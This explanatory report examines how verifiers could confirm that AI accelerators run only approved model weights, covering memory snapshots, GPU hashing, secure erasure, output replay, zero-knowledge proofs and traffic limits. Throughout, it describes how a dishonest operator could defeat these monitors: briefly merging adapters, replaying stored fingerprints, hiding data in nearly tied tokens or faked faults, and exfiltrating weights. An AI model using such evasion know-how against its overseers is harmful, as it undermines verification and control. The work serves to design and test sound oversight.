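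Training a language model normally takes a great deal of data as well. Shafipour and colleagues note that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, these would take up 60 TB, more than 400 times as much as the 140 GB of finished weights, so training on the chip would produce far more traffic than loading the weights. It would also take too long. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 70 billion parameters, and an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 200 years. A single chip therefore can't secretly create a model like this from a seed, although a large data centre has enough computing power.

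The prover can get around the limit more easily by using what the chip already holds. The count assumes a fixed program, but once the approved model is in memory, the chip can combine its 140 GB with every later input. A few bytes then have to describe only the difference between the approved model and the one the prover wants. Files in Dhayalkar's format for fine-tuned models also depend on a base model. Each file includes a short hash of that model, because the same numbers would produce a different model if a program applied them to different weights.

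Morris and colleagues improved a model's maths with 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. That is enough to specify 2²⁰⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁶² variants of the model, far too many for a verifier to test. Most are probably no better than the original, but the prover can find a good one by training elsewhere and then send only those 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 percent of their best performance. If that trend continues, a prover will need the least traffic to change the most capable approved models, and a limit on the number of bytes sent after loading will not prevent such changes.

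## Hashing the weights in device memory instead

A chip reads a model's weights for every token, so it normally has to keep any changed weights in device memory, however little data it took to change them. A verifier could therefore have the weights in memory hashed repeatedly while the model is in use. This is harder to arrange than a monitor on the link, because something has to read the memory of a chip that the prover operates. The chip's firmware, an ordinary program on the chip or separate hardware could do this, and each requires a different kind of trust.

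### Snapshots at random times

The idea goes back to Shavit's 2023 proposal for catching forbidden training runs. It relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to take snapshots of the weights:

1. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the weights to the host, which saves it in the prover's own storage.
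3. The firmware hashes the same weights, borrowing the chip's processing power to do it cheaply.
4. It stores the hash in on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume until the server has acknowledged the hash.

The random timing stops the prover from putting the approved weights back just before a snapshot. It also leaves no safe period for running altered weights afterwards, since the next snapshot could come immediately. Freezing the chip during hashing prevents other programs from moving altered weights out of memory that hasn't been hashed yet and into memory that has.

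The verifier can later ask for the data behind any hash. If the chip was only serving an approved model, the prover produces the matching weights, which Shavit considers an especially straightforward case. If the weights have changed, the prover has to supply a record of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that produced them. Rerunning parts of the training shows whether the record is true. This builds on proof-of-learning, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as a way to prove that a particular training process produced a model. Inventing a false record should be very hard, because even one chip's share of a large model, rounded to one bit per weight, has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. Snapshots could therefore distinguish declared fine-tuning from undeclared changes, which a hash made at loading cannot do.

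The verifier has to trust the firmware, and therefore the chip maker that writes and signs it. The chip must refuse unsigned firmware, as well as older signed versions that don't take snapshots. Shavit expects that a prover with unlimited physical access could defeat these protections, but would probably damage the chip in doing so. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. A chip maker that colluded with the prover could still hide a way to switch the snapshots off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip logging as medium, puts it one to five years away, and considers it worth trying on existing chips.

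### The chance of catching a change

If a chip takes on average f snapshots a day, and the wrong weights are in its memory for t days, the chance that at least one snapshot records them is

1 − e^(−f × t).

Shavit's examples assume one snapshot every ten days. The table compares that with higher rates for a single chip.

| Time the wrong weights are in memory | One snapshot every 10 days | One an hour | One a minute |
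|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.07% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 2.5% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One snapshot every ten days is enough for training runs that last weeks, but it would almost never catch a short change on one chip. If an operator made the same ten-minute change on 10,000 chips, however, a verifier who checked every hash would have a 99.9 percent chance of catching it, even at this lowest rate.

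If the hashes stay on the chips, inspectors have to collect them, and they may not visit every chip. Suppose a prover with 1,000 H100s uses ten of them for a year on a forbidden training run, about as much computation as GPT-3 needed. In any 30 days, each of the ten has a 95 percent chance of recording a snapshot. An inspector who picks a chip at random therefore finds evidence with a probability of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. For a 90 percent chance of finding it at least once, the inspectors need

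ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0095) ≈ 241 inspections over the year.

Shavit's own figure is 243 inspections. Checking a prover with 100,000 chips for a run of the same size would take about 24,300, because the ten chips are harder to find. Larger runs use more chips and need fewer inspections. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

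If the chips send their signed hashes to a server instead, the verifier can check all of them and needs inspections only to look for tampering. The main limit on the number of snapshots is then how long each one stops the chip.

### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry*, a tool that checks signed models on NVIDIA GPUs, gives the best measurements of how long this hashing takes. Each GPU thread hashes an 8,192-byte block, and the GPU then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

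Serving software scatters a model's layers around device memory, wherever there is a free block of the right size. The "coalesced" version of *Sentry* copies them into a single block before hashing them, which temporarily doubles the memory the model needs. There was room for this with the largest model tested, the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB. The 140 GB model from the earlier examples would need another 140 GB, and an MI300X has only 52 GB left after loading it. The "in-place" version uses a table of addresses to hash each layer where it is. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, and would need less than 1 GB for the 140 GB model if the extra memory grows in proportion to model size. It was also the fastest version in most tests.

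The tests covered models from 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters, mainly on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. In-place hashing was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, and the speedup was largest for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. A CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. If the 26 seconds were for SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, and hashing 140 GB at the same rate would take about 1.6 seconds. Checking once an hour would then use 0.04 percent of the chip's time, and checking once a minute would use 2.7 percent. A newer data-centre chip, with several times the memory speed, might be faster.

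*Sentry* also offers a lattice hash, which adds the hashes of the blocks together instead of arranging them in a tree. When a block changes, the program subtracts its old hash from the total and adds the new one. This could suit a model that rewrites some of its weights while it reads, because the program wouldn't have to hash the rest again. But these updates cover only the blocks the program knows have changed, so the verifier would still need occasional full hashes to find undeclared changes.

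*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes an Intel Labs framework that does similar hashing on Intel's Xe GPUs with SHA-256 and SHA-384. The framework is supposed to cut the time for checking a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The paper also gives a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under 0.1 seconds for the same model, which seems optimistic. Its estimate of the work is based on 64 operations for each 64-byte block of SHA-256, but 64 is the number of rounds, and each round takes many operations.

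The framework includes a command that would recheck a running model every 30 seconds. However, its sample PyTorch code hashes the model's file, then reopens the file to load the model. Someone could change the file between the two reads, and the hash never covers the weights in device memory. To detect changes made after loading, the program would have to hash the loaded tensors.

Hashing the weights before every answer would leave the least time to change them. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which describes an attack that corrupts weights by flipping bits in memory, tested this on a small GPU that shares its memory with the CPU. Checking an image-recognition model with 24.3 MiB of weights took 206 milliseconds. At that speed, hashing 140 GB of weights would take 19 minutes. *FATCAT* (2026), which studies similar faults in devices such as robots, suggests hashing only the layers most important for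 safety, or hashing everything at set intervals or when the device is idle. Those shortcuts are reasonable against accidents and some outside attackers, but a prover who knew about them would alter other layers or wait for each check to finish.

### Why a chip's report on itself is weak evidence

The GPU tools assume that whoever runs them wants a correct result, but under an AI agreement, the person running the check might be the one who changed the weights. *Sentry* considers only tampering before the model reaches GPU memory, and assumes that the user is honest. The Intel framework treats the GPU as trusted, and its attestation depends on TDX Connect, a future Intel feature for secure links between CPUs and GPUs.

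If the verifier asks a program on accelerator 7 for the hash of its weights, a dishonest program can store the approved fingerprint F and return it every time. To prevent this, the verifier can send a nonce that the program must hash together with the weights. The nonce must come before the weights because SHA-256 processes its input in order. If the nonce came last, the program could save the 32-byte intermediate result for the approved weights, delete the weights, and still compute the correct hash for any nonce.

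If the nonce is hashed first, the program needs all the approved weights each time. But the result is different for every request, so it can't be checked against a reference list. A party that has the weights, such as the auditing room, must compute the correct result.

The prover can still cheat by compressing the approved weights or storing them elsewhere. In DFloat11 format the weights take up 98 GB, leaving 94 GB of an MI300X for another model, and the program can unpack them as it hashes. The prover could also fetch them from the host when the request arrives, but this takes at least 2.2 seconds, and a monitor on the link would record the transfer. A neighbouring GPU could send them over NVLink faster than the chip can hash them, so there might be no noticeable delay.

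*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a timing test that checks whether a GPU is running an unmodified program. A program in an Intel TEE on the host's CPU sends the GPU unpredictable numbers. The GPU uses them to compute a checksum of the code it is running, reading that code in an unpredictable order. The CPU program then checks the answer and how long it took. The code keeps the whole GPU busy, so a modified version that needs even a few extra instructions should finish late.

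On an NVIDIA A100, the unmodified checksum code took 0.4941 seconds on average. When the researchers added one instruction to the checksum loop that did nothing, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, just above their alarm threshold of 0.4964 seconds. Checking the answer took 22 to 102 seconds, depending on the CPU.

That precision came from a simplified version without the defence against an attacker who runs altered code while computing the checksum from an untouched copy. That defence requires the code to rewrite itself as it runs, which reduced its use of the GPU to 75 percent of the peak and left an attacker some spare capacity. Ivanov and colleagues think GPU makers could close much of this gap. The test also assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact clock speed. The extra instruction slowed the program by only 0.7 percent, so a prover who secretly ran the chip 1 percent faster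 could hide it.

SAGE's checksum covers about half a megabyte of code and filler, while the weights are 267,000 times as large. An older system, SWATT, applied a timed checksum to a device's entire memory, but Ivanov and colleagues note that this takes too long on large memories. SAGE instead uses the verified code to hash the next program and start it directly, so that nothing else can take over. That program could hash the weights, although Ivanov and colleagues did not test this. The verifier would need to repeat the timing test before each new check, and to trust the GPU's hardware, NVIDIA's driver and Intel's TEE.

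### Reading the memory from outside

A separate device could read the weights so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the chip's programs. Besides the card in a spare PCIe slot, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the network card or the server's management module. The management module would be the easiest to replace, because it plugs in and has little effect on the accelerator's speed. Reading all 140 GB over PCIe would compete with other traffic on the link, so the device might check random samples most of the time.

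With all of these devices, as with the spare-slot card, an operator might substitute the approved weights somewhere along the way. The verifier also has to trust the accelerator's own memory controller, because it answers the read requests. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such reads, but Petrie and Aarne think the company may have to allow them anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several machines.

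A device inside the accelerator's package could read the memory without sending the data over PCIe. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025) proposes an open-source chiplet beneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The chiplet would observe data moving between the memory and the main chip, and it could take snapshots and sign statements about them. The verifier would not have to trust the main chip or its software. It would be difficult to reach the chiplet without damaging the package. The same design could suit accelerators from several companies because they use the same memory standard. Petrie and Aarne point out that makers of this memory are already trying to add processors to it for other reasons.

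The chiplet would have to be part of new accelerators, and both sides would have to trust its manufacture. Encryption could also prevent it from reading the weights. If the main chip encrypts data before storing it, a chiplet under the memory would see only the encrypted form and would need the main chip to supply the right keys. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted but introduced encryption for it with the B100.

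| Method | Reads the memory | Computes the hash | The verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | The chip's firmware | The firmware, using the chip's processor | The chip maker, with inspections for tampering |
| *Sentry* | A program on the GPU | The same program | The GPU and the person running the program |
| Intel framework, if applied to loaded weights | A program on the GPU | The same program | The GPU and, in future, Intel's TEE |
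| SAGE followed by a hashing program | A program that the timing test has led to | The same program | The GPU's hardware and clock speed, its driver and Intel's TEE |
| PCIe device or network card | The device, through the accelerator's memory controller | The device | The device and everything between it and the memory |
| Memory chiplet | The chiplet | The chiplet | The chiplet's maker and the package |

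### Changes that a snapshot can miss

An operator can merge an adapter into the weights in about 5 milliseconds, use the changed model for one answer, and then undo the merge. Subtracting the adapter leaves small rounding errors, so the next full hash would not match. A careful operator would instead restore the original matrices from a copy, which takes up 12 GB in the earlier example and fits easily into the free memory. A snapshot would then detect the change only if it were taken during the few seconds of use.

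An adapter that the program keeps separate from the approved weights doesn't change their hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* addresses this by hashing the base model and its adapter together, but only at start-up. A later check would have to find any adapter added or trained since then.

Hashing the weights in memory requires knowing which parts of memory hold them. If the verifier accepted the prover's description without checking the code, the prover could label a second model as KV cache, and a hash couldn't distinguish the two because both are long lists of numbers. Shavit suggests that the firmware record the areas the prover says contain weights, along with the compiled code, so that an auditor can check later how the code used its memory. A stricter option is to let the chip run only code that a trusted server has checked and signed, much as Apple does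 with iPhone apps.

A more thorough snapshot would cover all 192 GB and require an explanation for everything in it. Working data changes constantly, so the prover would have to save a copy of up to 52 GB each time, in addition to the weights it already has. For 1,000 chips with one snapshot every ten days, that is

1,000 × 36.5 × 52 GB ≈ 1.9 million GB a year,

or about €34,000 worth of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues use for recorded traffic. Hourly snapshots, which are much better at catching short changes, would cost about €8 million. The copies would also contain users' conversations, so the prover would have to protect them as carefully as the weights.

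Compressed models raise a different problem, because the chip may unpack the weights only briefly, a small part at a time. The auditor could match the compressed file in a snapshot to an approved pair of file and decoder, but that would not show that the chip had used that decoder.

Even a complete snapshot can't show which weights produced an answer. The chiplet could provide some evidence because it observes reads as well as contents. If the chip was busy generating text but rarely read the approved weights, it was probably running another model. A prover could have the chip read the approved weights and ignore them, but each full pass would take at least 26 milliseconds of an MI300X's memory time and slow the hidden model.

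Petrie also proposes that the chiplet recheck randomly chosen parts of the computation, which would test directly whether the claimed weights produced the recorded result. Because it would recheck only a sample, the chiplet could be much slower than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that continuously rechecking one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The chiplet could recheck only steps whose inputs and results pass through device memory, and fast kernels are designed to keep as many steps as possible inside the processor.

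## Wiping memory and recomputing outputs

A load record is stronger evidence if the verifier also knows what the chip held beforehand and checks the answers that come out afterwards. For accelerator 7, which received the approved 140 GB model at 09:00, the full procedure would be:

1. Before 09:00, the prover wipes the accelerator's memory, and the verifier checks that nothing else is left in it.
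2. At 09:00, the prover loads the approved weights and the serving program, and the monitor hashes both.
3. Until the next wipe, the monitor hashes everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, and the prover keeps the data behind the hashes.
4. The verifier picks some of the recorded answers at random.
5. The auditing room recomputes each of them from the recorded prompt and from weights that match fingerprint F.

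If the wipe succeeds and the record of inputs is complete, any model on the chip other than the approved one must have come from recorded data. Recomputing the outputs, which is called replay, then tests whether the approved model produced them.

### Filling memory so that nothing else fits

Proof of secure erasure requires the prover to fill the chip's entire memory with random-looking data that no program can compress, because the verifier can't rely on the chip's own report that its memory is empty. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. A prover who kept something else had to leave out some of this data, and the verifier will probably ask for a missing part.

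Suppose the prover wants to keep a model with 26 billion parameters at 4 bits each on an MI300X. It takes up 13 GB of the 192 GB, so 6.8 percent of the filling is missing. The chance that 100 random requests all miss the gap is

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009.

Finding a gap of 1 GB with 99 percent confidence takes about 880 requests.

The verifier could send all the filling over the network, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage on a 400-gigabit link. The engineers instead chose to send a short seed from which the machine computes the filling. The prover could then cheat by deleting the filling and recomputing each piece when the verifier asks for it. The verifier therefore sets a deadline, and recomputing the filling must take longer than the deadline allows.

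To make it slow, the program computes each value from earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k)),

where H is a hash function, n is the number of the value, and p₁ to p_k are the numbers of the earlier values it depends on. If value 4 depends on values 2 and 3, and value 3 depends on 1 and 2, a prover who has deleted everything must recompute the first three before it can give the fourth. In the real scheme, the program computes a much larger network of values and stores only those that take a long time to recompute.

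Amodo Design allows 1 millisecond for each reply. Its test machine's CPU computes 40.9 million hashes per second, so a cheating prover could compute 40,900 hashes before the deadline. The engineers chose a network in which recomputing any stored value takes at least 65,536 hashes.

### How long a wipe takes

The program spends most of its time computing values that it then discards. Filling 130 GiB of memory takes 4.4 billion stored values, but with a single large network the program has to compute 9.1 trillion, which would take about two and a half days. Splitting the memory into many small networks reduces this waste. Amodo Design tested this version on a machine with H200s and estimates that wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 compute tray (the GPUs' HBM and the host's memory, which lose their contents without power) would take 43 minutes. The figure was corrected because the first version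 of the post left out part of the security requirement.

Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole pod's volatile memory would also take tens of minutes, citing the same experiments. Trays can wipe their memory in parallel, so a bigger pod need not take longer. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of the machines' time if done daily and 0.4 percent if done weekly.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo Design tried to fill a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB, and the drive averaged 160 MiB per second over an hour and a half. At this rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help. Another option is to keep the drives outside the machines that need wiping, but the engineers have not yet worked out how to design such a data centre.

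Some memory cannot be wiped, because the wiping program needs an operating system and drivers. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the engineers wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. They expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on larger systems by using a minimal version of Linux, but they have not measured this. One GiB could hold a model with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or sixteen copies of the 66 MB adapter from the earlier example. A wipe can therefore rule out a large hidden model, but the prover could still keep the data for a small change to the approved model. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design lists wiping it as an open problem.

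The verifier also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or the prover could move the hidden data from one to the next. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with at most 0.2 for local memory, so a short enough deadline might in principle prevent this. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect the difference, and the 1-millisecond deadline leaves time for hundreds of such fetches. Disconnecting the machines from everything except the verifier's probe during the wipe would be more reliable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a test of whether data is in a GPU's own memory, based on how fast the GPU can hash it, but presents the results as indicators, not proof.

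### How replay exposes a different model

For each position in an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Many serving programs, including vLLM, then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance:

| Token | Approved model's score | Random number | Total |
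|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| lake | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The approved model writes "river". A hidden model might score "river" at 2.5 and "lake" at 3.5. Adding the same random numbers gives totals of 3.4 and 3.8, so the hidden model writes "lake". When the auditing room replays the answer with the approved weights, the recorded token "lake" has a total 1.6 points lower than "river".

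The prover must commit to the seed before the model answers. Otherwise the prover could have the hidden model write a short answer and then try seeds until the approved model produced the same words.

Replaying an answer takes less time than generating it, because the auditing room gives the model the prompt and the recorded answer together, and the model computes the scores for all positions in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that replay often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation.

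Rounding makes the comparison less clear, because the scores change slightly if the auditing room uses a different type of chip or batch size. This rarely matters when one token scores far higher than the others, but it can change the choice between two that are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the rest of a freely generated answer may be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. Replay avoids this divergence because the model computes the scores at every position from the recorded text instead of from newly generated text.

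### Testing for more than rounding error

Karvonen and colleagues based a statistical test on the size of the gap. For each token, the test computes how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. The gap is zero if the recorded token has the highest total, and the test limits very large gaps so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the result. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs on various approved setups.

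The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens for each configuration. Honest runs on different hardware chose the same token more than 98 percent of the time. The researchers imitated a dishonest or faulty operator by rounding the weights to 4 bits, storing the KV cache less precisely, changing the sampling settings or using the wrong seed. The test scored above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Detecting the less precise KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

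A simpler test measures the probability that the approved model assigns to each recorded token. It doesn't need the seed, but a prover can cheat without being caught. The researchers adjusted the randomness of a 4-bit model until its average score matched the original's. The simpler test then did little better than chance at telling the two models apart, while the seed-based test still worked.

Hardware type mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers counted runs on both A100s and H200s as honest, the acceptable range became so wide that the test missed the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in randomness. With matching hardware and software, the test caught these changes after a few thousand tokens. Using a different serving program, from Hugging Face, produced differences about as large as those from the less precise KV cache. The parties would therefore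 have to agree on which programs count as honest before choosing a threshold.

A second version of the test needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The operator saves a short summary of the model's internal values at each token, and the verifier compares it with its own. The summary shows that the approved model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A prover could let a hidden model write an answer and then run the approved model over it to produce a valid summary. Running both models would be expensive for a company using a cheaper model to save money, but a government hiding a forbidden model might accept the cost.

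None of these experiments used a secretly fine-tuned model. An unrelated model should be easier to detect than a rounded copy of the approved one. A small adapter could be harder to detect, because it may change answers on only a few subjects. The verifier would have to sample answers on those subjects to find it.

### Bit-identical replay

Exact agreement would remove the need for a threshold. Cankaya found in June 2026 that repeated runs give identical results if the hardware type, the software and a few other conditions stay the same. The auditing room doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary CPU. To imitate one of the GPUs' built-in approximations, the program uses a 4 GB table of the chip's result for every possible 32-bit input. In a test with 4,000 tokens of text, the program reproduced all 71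 million intermediate values it compared in one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

Emulation on CPUs is slow, but the sample can be small. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and a daily sample of 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens. Three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but about 30 would be needed if emulation takes ten times as much work. Larger samples of very long texts could require a few thousand processors.

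Rounding errors can also reveal extra work. A prover might add secret requests to the batch of declared ones that the chip processes together. Changing the batch size often changes the order of the additions, so the recorded results may differ from those expected for the declared size. This evidence disappears with newer kernels that give the same results for every batch size, but those kernels also make replay simpler because nobody has to record the size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20 percent for Thinking Machines' version, while DeepSeek reports minimal loss with its own.

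The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that it could cover them, because they use the same basic operations, and repeated runs of such models on GPUs were identical in most cases. Training is harder to reproduce because some of its standard kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order, so developers would have to choose the repeatable versions.

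### How many answers to check

Suppose a different model wrote 1 percent of the answers, and replay always detects it. The chance that n random checks find only honest answers is 0.99ⁿ. For 99 percent confidence, the verifier needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2.

If 1 percent of answers are false, a verifier must replay 459 randomly chosen answers to have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one false answer, compared with about 300 for a 95 percent chance. If each replay detects a false answer only 90 percent of the time, the chance of catching one per check falls from 1 to 0.9 percent, and the number of checks needed for 99 percent confidence rises to 510.

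False alarms are the greater difficulty with an approximate test. If the test wrongly fails 1 percent of honest answers, 459 checks of an honest prover will produce four or five failures, about as many as the verifier would expect from a prover who cheats 1 percent of the time. The verifier could combine the scores of many answers before deciding, or use exact replay. A test repeated every day will also eventually fail by chance. *Anytime-valid* tests, the subject of *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), control the error rate no matter how often someone looks at the results.

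### What approximate replay lets through

A prover can use the tolerance for rounding errors to send hidden messages. Wherever two tokens are nearly tied, the serving program could choose the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1, and either choice would pass the test. An outsider with the same model and seed could find the tied positions and read the message.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out how much data could leave this way. Their concern was a thief who takes over a server and hides the model's weights in its answers to users. They counted the tokens that the test would accept at each position, since a choice among k tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the total was under 0.5 percent of what the answers could carry without any check. (The paper's abstract gives the rate of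 false alarms as 1 percent and its main text as 0.01 percent.)

The Oxford estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes from this result. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice among them carries about 17 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is just under 0.1. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, so their worst case for 200,000 GPUs is 40 megabits per second.

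That is 5 MB per second, enough to send out a 66 MB adapter in 13 seconds and a 1 TB model in a little over two days. Rinberg and colleagues instead get over 200 days for a 1 TB model, because they assume a service that sends only 1 TB of data a day. The test can therefore be adequate for a small service but too weak for a very large cluster.

The estimate is an upper bound, and a real scheme would probably achieve less. Only about 2 percent of tokens in the experiments had more than one acceptable choice. If each of these carried one bit, the cluster could send 8 megabits per second, and sending the 1 TB model would take nearly 12 days. But a prover might write prompts that produce more such tokens. Exact replay would remove this channel because only one token would be correct at each position.

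### Faults and missing records

A failed replay may have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. They also describe tests in which some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the developer's own version in how they used software tools. Replay would probably have flagged both as violations.

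Under Cankaya's proposal, a prover that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the prover produces the data but the recomputed answer differs, someone has to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault, a mistake in the recorded settings or a false claim. Someone also has to investigate if the auditing room's computers get different answers from one another.

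A prover could also fake faults to send messages. Meta's experience of training Llama 3 suggests that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If a failure interrupts an answer that could have had 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop carries about 13 bits. 96 such failures would carry roughly 1 kilobit a day, which is negligible beside 40 megabits per second. The verifier could investigate an operator who reported many more failures than that.

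Storage is affordable, but it must be reliable because the prover has to keep the recorded data for as long as the agreement allows checks, possibly for years.

The records contain users' private conversations, and the auditing room also needs the model's weights. The room normally releases only hashes, but a verifier's computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement. Cankaya would limit the number of these disagreements. Secrecy must be stricter in this room than in the rest of the data centre, because a few well-chosen bits about a customer or an algorithm could be valuable. An agreement would need either a very secure room in every data centre or a safe way to bring private data to a shared one.

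### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the auditing room unnecessary. They let a prover show that a computation on private data gave a certain result, and a verifier can check the proof without learning anything else about the data. The prover could show that the committed weights and a hidden prompt produced the recorded answer without sending the weights or the prompt to any of the verifier's computers.

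These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Cankaya uses measurements of zkLLM, a system designed for language models. On an A100, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could do the original computation in well under a second. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens, but this assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya would prove one pass over the finished text, as in replay.

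Sampling then makes the computing time manageable. At 803 seconds each, the 459 checks from the earlier example would take one A100 a little over four days. If a data centre set aside 100 of its 200,000 GPUs, the prover could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times as large to take about ten times as long, but this extrapolates well beyond the models anyone has tested.

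Rounding is also a problem for these proofs because they use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. The proved scores therefore differ slightly from the real ones. Nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding inside such a proof. The usual proof systems hide the model's weights but reveal its design, such as the number of layers.

### Work that produces no answers

Replay can test only what leaves the chip, so it misses a prover who answers every user with the approved model and trains another model in the remaining time. The traffic will not reveal the results of that training if they stay in the building for later use. Cankaya suggests comparing the work a chip could have done with the tokens it produced, but the supporting research is still unpublished. A wipe would erase the secret model if the prover had nowhere to save it, and random snapshots of memory might reveal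 it before the wipe.

The prover could also try to send results out by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than blocking them completely. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a 140 GB model would take 35 years, but a 66 MB adapter would take only six days.

### Traffic limits

Several researchers want to restrict secret training by limiting how much data groups of machines can exchange. Machines that train one large model together have to exchange gradients at every step, while machines that serve a model only need to receive prompts and send answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that each training step for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, produces 1.3 TB of gradients. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is more than 100 GB per second, compared with around 1 MB per second for serving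 the same model on 72 GPUs.

The researchers tested a limit of 1 MB per second between two machines with two A100s each. Serving text stayed far below the limit, and generating images peaked at 700 KB per second. Ordinary training used 2 to 3 GB per second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, in which each machine trained alone for 500 steps before sharing its results. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which the monitor detected. The monitor was ordinary software on the prover's machines, so a real prover could easily have falsified its readings.

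The limit also slows loading. At 1 MB per second, the 140 GB model would take 39 hours to reach a machine. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, among other solutions, first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which checks that they are permitted and then passes them on at full speed.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser limit for larger groups. Each pod of 72 GPUs could exchange up to 1 gigabit per second with the outside in each direction, and a router would send users' requests to pods at random. The aim is to stop anyone training a model ten times as large as today's biggest. Lucid assumes that such a model has 60 trillion parameters and needs at least 480 TB of memory during training. A pod has 13.5 TB of HBM, or 30.5 TB including the memory attached to its CPUs, so training would take at least 36 pods using only HBM, or 16 using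 both kinds of memory. These pods would have to work together over slow links, and the random routing would send most messages between them to the wrong pod.

Lucid estimates that training would then take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours, provided the operator cannot choose which pods are behind which router. If it could, the factor might fall to about 25. Both figures come from an analysis that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude, and the company has not built the system. The system's advantage over replay is that the verifier never needs the weights or users' data. But operators would have to move web searches and other tools out of the pods, since the pods could only receive prompts and return answers.

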